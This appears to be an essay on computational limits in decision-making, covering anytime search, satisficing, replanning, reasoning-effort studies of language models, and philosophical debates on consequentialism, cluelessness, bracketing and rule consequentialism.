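An anytime algorithm always has an answer ready and tends to improve it the longer it runs. Monte Carlo tree search is an example, because the agent can stop after any simulated run and take the action that looks best so far. When it stops, the agent can't be sure that a little more searching wouldn't have found a better action.

The improvement may also come unevenly. In another of Conitzer and Sandholm's examples, a newspaper company has one night to plan its delivery routes in three cities. With five hours of computing, it saves the most, 2.5, by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it saves the most, 4, by spending them all on the third city. Finding the best way to divide the time is NP-complete in general, even if the company can predict exactly what each hour will save. The problem is tractable if returns always diminish,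 but many algorithms have a set-up phase in which nothing improves.

In these examples, nothing changes while the agent plans. *Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) studies games that continue during planning. In its version of Pac-Man, the ghosts keep moving while Monte Carlo tree search runs in the background for up to four frames. A fast neural network, which needs about two milliseconds per move, steers in the meantime. The search plans for the position the agent will have reached by the time the search ends.

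A second, small network sets how many frames the agent spends planning. It runs so much faster than the search that this choice takes almost no time. Agents with this network did better than agents with a fixed planning time in Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, and in versions of Hex and Go played against the clock.

### Taking the first good enough action

Satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means accepting the first option that meets a set standard. How well it works depends on the standard. The table shows average results for an agent with 100 candidate actions, each equally likely to have any whole-number value from −40 to 40. Simulating an action reveals its value and takes 1 point off the agent's result.

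| Rule | Actions simulated | Value of chosen action | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the first with a positive value | 2.0 | 20.5 | 18.5 |
| Take the first worth at least 28 | 6.2 | 34.0 | 27.8 |
| Simulate all and take the best | 100 | 39.6 | −60.4 |

The threshold of 28 comes from the value of computation. If the best action so far is worth 27, one more simulation improves on it by 1.12 points on average, which is more than the penalty for running it. At 28, the average improvement is 0.96 points, which is less than the penalty, so the agent should stop.

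A satisficing agent settles for slightly less than the highest value, and it needs a rough idea of what values are available. If no action were worth 28, this agent would search the whole list.

### Smaller searches and simpler models

Shortening the horizon saves the most computation when the agent searches through sequences of actions. With 30 actions at each step, a two-step search simulates 930 segments, and a three-step search simulates 27,930. But a shorter horizon makes the agent ignore delayed effects, and ignoring them led Kanwal and colleagues' network moderator to the wrong policy.

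Considering 15 actions per step instead of 30 reduces the three-step search to 3,615 segments, but the agent misses any good plan that uses a discarded action. Alpha-beta search avoids this loss by skipping only moves that can't affect the final choice. Russell's Othello program saved more work by examining only some of the opponent's replies and estimating statistically how damaging the worst of all the replies was likely to be. However, it could lose the game to a reply it hadn't examined.

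A coarser model also reduces the number of situations to consider. If ten robots share a floor of 100 squares and the designer merges the squares into blocks of four, the number of combinations of positions falls by a factor of about a million. But the model can't predict whether two robots in the same block will collide or pass each other.

Some problems have a structure that makes exact prediction easy, like the chain from rain to a late caretaker to a locked gate. In a larger network, the amount of computation depends mainly on how many variables the program has to consider together. If it never needs more than five of 100 yes-or-no variables at once, it can use about 100 tables of 32 entries each. The agent loses no accuracy if the world really has this structure. Designers sometimes impose it by leaving weak influences out of the model, which makes the predictions wrong when those influences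 matter. If rain slows both of the delivery robot's routes, a model that omits this shared influence will underestimate the chance that both are slow on the same day.

### Storing results as rules

An agent that often meets the same situation can work out the answer once and save it. Stenseke and Balkenius tested three agents in ten recurring situations. The first kept comparing every recorded value. The second saved its best actions as rules, a method they liken to rule consequentialism, and chose as well as the first with a twentieth of the computing steps. The third was a satisficing agent, which repeated any action it had found to have a positive value. It was much faster than the first, but its choices were only satisfactory. Each agent made 300 decisions, and all three stabilized after about 100.

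The experiment is limited as a model of real decisions. The agents tried actions for real, so the two that looked for the best action took even the worst one in each situation once. Stenseke and Balkenius accept that this makes sense only if no action is devastating. An agent could try the actions in a simulator instead, but the agent's rules would then contain the simulator's errors.

The situations also never changed. A delivery robot that saved the rule "take the courtyard" would keep going there after the caretaker started locking the gate. It could recalculate after a bad result, but it would still miss improvements, such as a quicker new route. Occasional checks would find these, but they would use up some of the computation that the rule saves.

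A trained policy, such as the fast network in Muppidi and colleagues' games, resembles a large set of stored rules, but nobody can read and check them one by one.

### Keeping to a plan

Recalculating too often can do harm even when computation is unlimited. Winfield's robot reached neither of the two people it could have rescued because it kept turning from one to the other. An agent with two equally good plans needs a reason to continue with the one it has started.

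The simplest remedy is to switch plans only when the other plan looks better by some margin. Suppose a robot compares two equally good plans 20 times, and each estimate has a new random error with a standard deviation of 1 minute. If the robot always follows the plan that looks better, it will switch about ten times. If it switches only when the other plan looks at least 3 minutes better, it will switch about once in 60 comparisons. The robot may then miss a real improvement of less than 3 minutes. The margin also has to be large compared with the errors, which may be why a margin of 0.2 didn't stop the humanoid version of Winfield's robot from switching.

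How firmly an agent should commit to a plan depends on how fast its surroundings change. In 1991 David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested this in a simulated grid world. When the world changed slowly, agents that finished their plans before reconsidering did better than agents that reconsidered often, but the order reversed when the world changed fast.

Language models have the same difficulty. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.3-70B explore a network of paths and play Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft. They told it to write a new plan every step, every two steps, every four steps and so on, or never. In both tasks, it did best at an intermediate frequency. When it planned at every step, it used the most computation and backtracked the most. Paglieri and colleagues attribute this to instability, which does more harm when the model replans more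 often and when more of its plans are poor.

Telling the model to plan "only when necessary" didn't work, because it tended to plan either always or never. Paglieri and colleagues therefore trained a much smaller model, first on examples with varied planning intervals and then by trial and error, with a penalty for the length of its plans. The smaller model slightly outscored the larger one in Crafter while writing 85 per cent less text. These models are now old, but the problem of when to replan isn't specific to them.

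### How reasoning models divide their effort

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer or act. The number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in these steps is a rough guide to how much the models compute. Many providers let users choose a level of effort.

An agent can learn about a problem by thinking, or by acting and looking at the result. *The Danger of Overthinking* (2025) calls the choice between them the reasoning-action dilemma, and reports that reasoning models consistently relied more on internal simulation than on feedback from the environment.

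Too little thinking can also be wasteful. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon et al., 2026) tested eight models at different levels of effort. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.6-luna replaced thinking with a longer series of actions. It averaged 21.5 calls on tasks that took it 5.4 calls at low effort, and the total cost was 4.6 times as high. In one *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) test, Claude Sonnet 5 similarly used more tokens per solved task at low effort (13,274) than at medium effort (9,741).

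Models don't always do their longest thinking where it is most useful. An agent should think more after a surprise, because a surprise suggests that its model of the situation is wrong, which raises the value of computation. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) measured how much models wrote after different moves in mazes with switches. Claude typically wrote 579 tokens after a move that made progress, but only 234 after a move that changed nothing.

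More thinking wouldn't necessarily have solved the mazes. Kimi and Qwen wrote more than 20 times as many tokens as Claude for each new square they discovered. They explored more of the maze than Claude did, but each solved only one maze, while Claude solved four. The models failed to work out what the switches did, and they couldn't learn that by thinking longer about a maze if they had never flipped a switch in it.

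### When longer deliberation stops helping

In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied when reasoning stops being useful by cutting off the reasoning of six open models at many points and having them answer 16 times from each point. On average, the models produced 64 per cent of their tokens after accuracy first reached its peak, and their accuracy at the end was 9 percentage points below that peak.

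Part of this drop may be the optimiser's curse. If a model answers a question correctly half the time wherever it stops, and accuracy at each point is measured from 16 answers, each measurement has a standard error of 12.5 points. The best of ten independent measurements will then be about 19 points too high on average, and the model will seem to get worse after that point even though its true accuracy is the same. The evidence that much of the reasoning is unnecessary is stronger than the evidence for the size of the loss. On a set of school mathematics problems, 79 per cent of the tokens came after the peak, but accuracy fell by less than 2 points.

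Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, distinguish verbose overthinking, which only wastes computation, from harmful overthinking, in which a model reaches the right answer and then abandons it. Lucky guessing doesn't seem to be the main cause of the harmful kind, though some of the early right answers could be guesses. If it were, harmful overthinking should be more common in multiple-choice questions than in open-ended ones, but it was less than half as common. The usual methods for stopping early cut verbose overthinking by up to half but didn't reduce the harmful kind. Stopping at the first correct answer would prevent harmful overthinking, but that requires already knowing the answer.

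*When2Think* (2026) reports that giving every problem less reasoning lowers accuracy on the harder ones. In *ScrambleToolBench*, both tested models completed more tasks at higher effort. But the gains can stop at the top of the effort scale. In Sun and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 of 89 command-line tasks at high effort and 73 at the next level up. It solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved at high effort. It attempted each task only once per level, so the decline could be due to chance, but the extra computation brought no visible benefit.

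Sun and colleagues recommend starting at the lowest effort and trying again at the highest only if a check shows that the first attempt failed. On the terminal tasks, this raised GPT-5.6-sol's success rate to 88.6 per cent, from 83.0 per cent when it always used the highest effort, and lowered the cost by 17 per cent. The comparison slightly favours the recommended method, because it gets a second attempt and the fixed setting doesn't. The method also needs a reliable check and a task that the agent can safely repeat, which rules out sending a payment or steering a car. When the models chose their own level of effort from the task description, they did no better overall than random allocation.

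Training may improve such choices. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) includes the value of computation in the training reward. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PORA*, measured that value directly. They copied an agent in the middle of a task, gave one copy a short reasoning allowance and the other a long one for the next step, and let both finish. A small controller learned from these pairs to predict how much a long allowance would improve the result and how much later work it would save. It subtracts a penalty when the remaining budget is tight. In some tests the agent had 8,192 reasoning tokens for up to 20 steps, so a long allowance of 1,024 at every step would have used them all in eight steps.

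| Percentage of tasks solved | Always short | Always long | Controller chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, stored as key-value pairs | 74.2 | 73.5 | 77.4 |
| Memory, stored as vectors | 71.0 | 74.8 | 81.3 |
| Memory, stored as a running summary | 79.4 | 83.9 | 81.3 |
| Programming | 68.3 | 73.0 | 73.8 |
| Customer service | 70.0 | 70.0 | 72.5 |
| Mathematics | 91.8 | 95.0 | 95.4 |

In the last three rows, the controller and the better fixed allowance differ only slightly, by a single task each in programming and customer service. But in programming the controller matched the long allowance with half as many tokens. It did worse than the long allowance in one of the memory tests, apparently because it cut reasoning that the agent needed.

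## Whether these limits count against consequentialism

An agent that stops computing early or saves its answers as rules will sometimes take an action that isn't the best one open to it. By a consequentialist standard, it then acts wrongly. If no agent can avoid this, the fault may lie with the standard. The argument has three premises:

1. Consequentialism requires an agent to take the action with the best consequences.
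2. Finding that action is intractable, and in some cases impossible.
3. An agent ought to do only what it can.

If all three are true, consequentialism can't guide an agent.

Stenseke (2025) argues for the second premise in detail in *How to build nice robots*. He surveys the complexity results for combining actions, inferring causes and planning with hidden states, and similar results for following general rules, playing games, reasoning in logic and learning from examples. He concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. Most of these results depend on P ≠ NP or a similar conjecture.

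Worst-case results rule out a perfect machine in this sense, one that would quickly find the best action in every situation it could face. But a machine with a particular job may never meet the hard cases. Stenseke accepts that intractability may not matter when an agent has only four actions to combine.

Brundage (2014), in *Limitations and risks of machine ethics*, had reached a similar conclusion less formally, with arguments that aren't specific to consequentialism. He argues that machine ethics can make ethical behaviour more likely but can't guarantee it, because of the nature of ethics, the limits of computation and the complexity of the world. He adds that even a complete technical solution wouldn't ensure good results for society.

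### The Moral Tractability Thesis

Stenseke's more general Moral Tractability Thesis holds that the limits of tractable computation apply to moral behaviour, moral problem-solving and moral thinking. It extends the idea from cognitive science that a theory of how people think is probably wrong if it would require their brains to solve intractable problems.

He also counts a method as tractable if its running time grows steeply only with some part of the problem that stays small. Suppose a method takes $2^k n$ steps, where $n$ is the number of possible actions and $k$ is how many of them interact. With 1,000 actions, it takes 32,000 steps if five interact, but more than a billion billion if 50 do.

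Stenseke wants to use the thesis when deciding whom to blame. A paramedic who has ten seconds to choose doesn't show a moral failing by missing an option that would have taken an hour to work out, but someone who had the hour and didn't look for the option may have shown one.

He also proposes the thesis as a test for moral theories. A theory meant to guide an agent shouldn't require the agent to solve problems it lacks the resources to solve, and philosophers should revise a theory that does. But he suggests that, for any agent, some form of guidance will produce the most moral value the agent's resources allow. If moral value depends only on outcomes, choosing guidance in this way is itself consequentialist. The thesis therefore counts against one way of using consequentialism, working out the best action afresh each time.

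### A standard and a method

The first premise can be read as a claim about what would objectively be best or as a guide to choosing with limited information, a distinction Card and Smith (2020) draw in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*. In 1971, Eugene Bales used a similar distinction to defend utilitarianism, arguing that the theory can correctly state what makes actions right even if it is useless as a procedure for identifying right actions.

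Peter Railton took this further in 1984. In his example, Juan makes an extra trip to see his wife, Linda, who is feeling low, although the fare would do more good if he sent it to a charity that digs wells. The trip is wrong by the consequentialist standard. But a man detached enough to choose the charity might do less good over his whole life, so the same standard may favour being someone like Juan. Railton concludes that a consequentialist can have reason to develop dispositions that will sometimes lead to wrong actions.

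People can often apply the consequentialist standard without knowing which action is best, which matters because a standard that nobody could apply would be of little interest. Winfield's robot often reached neither of the two proxy humans, and anyone can see that this is worse than reaching one. A designer can also run two control programs through the same trials and keep the one with the better average outcome.

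This answers the philosophical objection better than the practical one. A designer still has to give the machine a method and settle details that a human consequentialist can leave vague. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) point out in *Which consequentialism?* that consequentialist theories contain many "free variables" on which people's intuitions conflict.

### What an agent can do

The third premise is also ambiguous. In *Consequentialism and Moral Responsibility*, Mason (2015) discusses a case in which the only way to save someone's life is to beat the former world champion Anatoly Karpov at chess. An ordinary player can do this in the sense that they are physically able to make the winning moves. In a more important sense they can't, because they don't know which moves those are. Similarly, an agent facing an intractable problem is often able to carry out the best action but unable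 to find it.

Mason therefore replaces "ought implies can" with a Responsibility Constraint, which requires a theory to define right action so that it would be reasonable to hold an agent responsible for acting rightly or wrongly. It would be unreasonable to hold someone responsible for losing to Karpov, or for results that nobody could have foreseen.

Many consequentialists accept a constraint of this kind and define the right action by its expected consequences instead of its actual ones. Frank Jackson gave a well-known argument for doing so in 1991. A doctor can treat a patient's skin complaint with one of three drugs. Drug A will relieve it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, and the doctor can't tell which is which. If relief is worth 8, a cure 10 and death −1,000, the expected value of B or C is

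$$0.5\times10+0.5\times(-1{,}000)=-495$$

The doctor should prescribe A, even though it certainly isn't the drug with the best actual result.

This deals with missing information but not with the computational problem. The goal in the planning problems with hidden states is already to find the policy with the highest expected value, and they are still intractable or undecidable. An agent may have all the evidence it needs but not enough time to work out what follows from it.

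### How close is close enough

Stenseke mostly sets aside the option of requiring only a good approximation of the best outcome, because someone would have to justify how far short an agent may fall. A method that guarantees 90 per cent of the best result is fine for planning a morning's deliveries, but in a disaster where the best plan would save 1,000 people, it allows 100 avoidable deaths. Requiring only that an action be permissible raises the same problem, since someone must decide how good an action has to be to count as permissible.

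Consequentialists can answer without setting a fixed percentage by having the agent apply Russell and Wefald's rule for when to stop computing, with the harm of delay as the penalty. In the disaster, the agent should keep looking for a better plan until further search would cause more deaths than it was likely to prevent, though it may misjudge when that point comes.

### Whether other theories do better

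If a rival theory escaped these limits, that would be a reason to prefer it, at least as a method. Checking a plan against a list of forbidden actions is fast, but most moral rules refer to results. Caspar Oesterheld argues in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering that nobody objects to lifting an arm and bending a forefinger in itself. The movement is wrong when the hand is pointing a gun at somebody, because of what will happen next.

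According to Stenseke, a rule saves computation only if the machine can reliably recognise the situations the rule covers and the prescribed response is right in all of them. "Do not harm others" mostly means avoiding collisions for a self-driving car, but there may be no end to the ways a robot in a classroom could cause harm.

A rule such as "act as everyone could agree to act" requires predictions about other people, which can lead back to the problem of finding a good equilibrium. Stenseke exempts theories in which an authority, such as God or the law, sets the rules. A machine with a stored instruction for every situation could act at once, but people would have to write those instructions, and they would disagree about them.

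Virtue ethics judges agents by their character, which they develop through experience, so a machine that followed it would have to learn. Suppose it is choosing among a million possible definitions of courage, one of which is exactly right. By a standard result in learning theory, the number of labelled examples it needs in order to be 99 per cent sure of picking a definition that is wrong at most 1 per cent of the time is

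$$\frac{1}{0.01}\ln\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{0.01}\approx1{,}842$$

The machine could test all million definitions against the examples. But the number of possible definitions usually grows exponentially with the number of features they can mention, and for many kinds of definition, finding one that fits the examples is NP-hard.

Computational limits therefore give little reason to reject consequentialism in favour of another theory, though they may favour simple rules for a particular job.

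### Effects that nobody can foresee

More computing would help with the problems described so far, but it wouldn't solve one that James Lenman described in 2000. Many actions affect who will be born, and their effects then spread through all later history. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) summarise Lenman's view that the foreseeable consequences are only "a drop in the ocean". Even an enormous computer couldn't predict the rest, because small differences can grow quickly.

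In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves describes someone who stops on the way home to help an old lady across the road. This slightly changes the timing of the rest of both their journeys, so they delay or hurry other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a difference of seconds is very likely to change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is then born, who does different things and has different descendants.

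These effects probably don't cancel out. Suppose that helping is worth 1 point, and that a million later differences each add or subtract 1 point with equal probability. On average, their total is about 800 points above or below zero. The chance that helping turns out better overall is only 50.04 per cent.

Greaves argues that the agent can still use expected value to choose here. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a future dictator, there is an equally plausible story in which walking past her does. The million later differences have an expected total of zero, so the expected value of helping is still 1 point higher. Greaves calls cases like this simple cluelessness.

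Lenman had objected that this reasoning depends on a principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. In its general form, the principle leads to contradictions. For example, the chance that a book of unknown colour is red is one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but one tenth if they are ten colours. Greaves replies that a restricted version of the principle must be sound, even if nobody can yet state it exactly, because medical statistics and everyday reasoning rely on something like it. The two stories about the dictator match so exactly that anything but equal probabilities would be arbitrary.

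### When the reasons don't cancel

Greaves thinks a different kind of case, which she calls complex cluelessness, is more serious. The Against Malaria Foundation gives out insecticide-treated bednets, and charity evaluators rank it highly because the nets prevent children's deaths. Saving those children also affects the size of the population for generations. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad, and it is unclear how to weigh them. The arguments don't mirror each other as the stories about the dictator do, so the agent has no good reason to treat the two possibilities as equally likely.

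Suppose a donation brings a direct benefit of 1 point, and its effect on population is worth either +10 or −10. If $p$ is the probability that the effect is good, the expected value of donating is

$$1+10p-10(1-p)=20p-9$$

which is positive only if $p$ is above 0.45. An agent that settles on 0.46 should donate, while one that settles on 0.44 shouldn't, and the evidence may be far too weak to support either figure over the other.

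Greaves explores the idea that the agent should keep a range of probabilities instead. If the range runs from 0.3 to 0.7, the expected value lies anywhere between −3 and +5. Under a liberal rule, an action is permissible unless some alternative is better across the whole range, so the agent may donate or not. Under a restrictive rule, an action is permissible only if no alternative is better anywhere in the range, so donating and not donating are both wrong, although the agent has to do one of them.

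More evidence about population growth might narrow the range, but more computing with the same evidence wouldn't. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would leave even the person helping the old lady without an answer.

### Replies to cluelessness

Some philosophers accept that people may be clueless but deny that this counts against consequentialism. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, compares the objection to scepticism about the external world. Even if people couldn't know whether tables exist, there might still be tables. A reply to Lenman with the same title as his paper, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, argues that the question of what matters comes before the question of whether anyone can keep track of it. Greaves adds that any plausible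 moral theory gives consequences some weight, so the problem isn't confined to consequentialists.

These replies defend consequentialism as a standard but don't give the donor a way to decide what to do. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) proposes one. The agent sets aside, or brackets, the consequences it is clueless about and decides based on the rest. In the bednet case, it is clueless about the effects on future generations but not about the effects on the children who would otherwise catch malaria, so it should donate.

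Bracketing has two versions, which differ in a small example. Suppose an action gives Ann 1 point for certain. It also either takes 3 points from Ben and gives 1 to Carl, or takes 3 from Carl and gives 1 to Ben, and the agent can only place the probability of each between 0.1 and 0.9. Ben's expected result could be positive or negative, and so could Carl's. Bottom-up bracketing sets aside the people about whom the agent is clueless. Only Ann is left, so the agent takes the action, even though the three people are certain to lose 1 point in total. Top-down bracketing looks for the largest groups about which the agent isn't clueless. Here the largest group is all three people, who are certain to lose overall, so the agent does nothing.

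*Bottom-Up Bracketing* defends the first version by arguing that reasons to help come from individual people, so the agent should assess each person's prospects before adding anything up. The paper accepts that the agent may then choose an option that is worse in every possible case. This is a serious drawback for a theory whose appeal lies in making things go better. The paper also accepts that whether the view still counts as consequentialist depends on how narrowly one uses the word.

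Both versions can also rank options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. An agent with such rankings might pay for a series of swaps and end up with the option it started with and less money. Kollin and colleagues show that a natural extension of their method to repeated choices avoids this loss. They also argue that bracketing favours helping people in the near term over trying to shape the distant future.

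### Following the best rules

Rule consequentialism changes what the agent has to evaluate. On this view, the right action is the one that follows the best set of rules, and the best rules are those with the best consequences. Card and Smith write the usual view, act consequentialism, and rule consequentialism as

$$a^*=\arg\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[v(c)\mid a\bigr]$$

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,v(s_{t+1})\,\Big|\,\pi\Bigr]$$

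Here $c$ stands for the consequences of an action $a$, $v$ for their value, $\pi$ for a policy or set of rules, $s_{t+1}$ for the state of the world after step $t$, and $\gamma$ for the weight the agent gives to later times.

The second formula describes a planning problem like those for Markov decision processes, so finding the best rules can be as hard as finding the best plan. The agent saves computation only if someone has already found the rules, or if it considers only simple ones. Card and Smith cite Brad Hooker's argument that individuals can't accurately work out the best action in each situation, and John Harsanyi's argument that rules help people coordinate and give them better incentives.

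The classic objection to rule consequentialism is that an agent should break a rule when it can see that doing so would be better. Oesterheld presents this as a dilemma. If the rules can be arbitrarily detailed, the best rule is to do whatever has the best consequences, which makes rule consequentialism the same as act consequentialism. If the rules have to be simple, they will sometimes require a worse action. He adds that an intelligent act consequentialist would make rules for itself anyway, to save computation, but would be free to drop them.

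### If machines predict better

Hooker's argument depends on agents being fallible, so it should weaken as they become less fallible. Suppose a care robot has a rule never to give medicine without a doctor's approval. Breaking the rule gains 1 point when the case is a real exception and loses 9 when it isn't. The robot should break the rule only if it is more than 90 per cent sure that the case is a real exception.

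That is hard when exceptions are rare. If one case in 1,000 is a real exception, and the robot classifies 99 per cent of both kinds of case correctly, only about 9 per cent of the exceptions it reports will be real. Even a robot that recognised every real exception should trust its reports only if it raised a false alarm in fewer than one in 9,000 ordinary cases. But a good enough robot could do that, and the rule would then do more harm than good. To this extent, the objection to rule consequentialism grows stronger as machines predict better.

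Harsanyi's argument depends less on the limits of prediction. In the trust game, suppose player 2 is a machine that could do more good by giving the $300 to a hospital than by returning $200 to player 1. If it always does what it predicts will be best, it will keep the money, and a player 1 who mainly wants her money back will send nothing. A machine that reliably returns the $200 has $100 left for the hospital, while the other machine has nothing. Making the machine better at prediction doesn't change this. If player 1 can also predict the machine better, she has even less reason to send money to one that would keep it. The designer may therefore have a consequentialist reason to build a machine that keeps its promises even when it can see that breaking one would do more good.

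Such a machine might also keep a promise when the result would be terrible. Hooker's rule consequentialism includes a rule to prevent disasters, even if this means breaking other rules. A machine with that rule must be able to tell a disaster from a false alarm, and player 1 must believe that it can.
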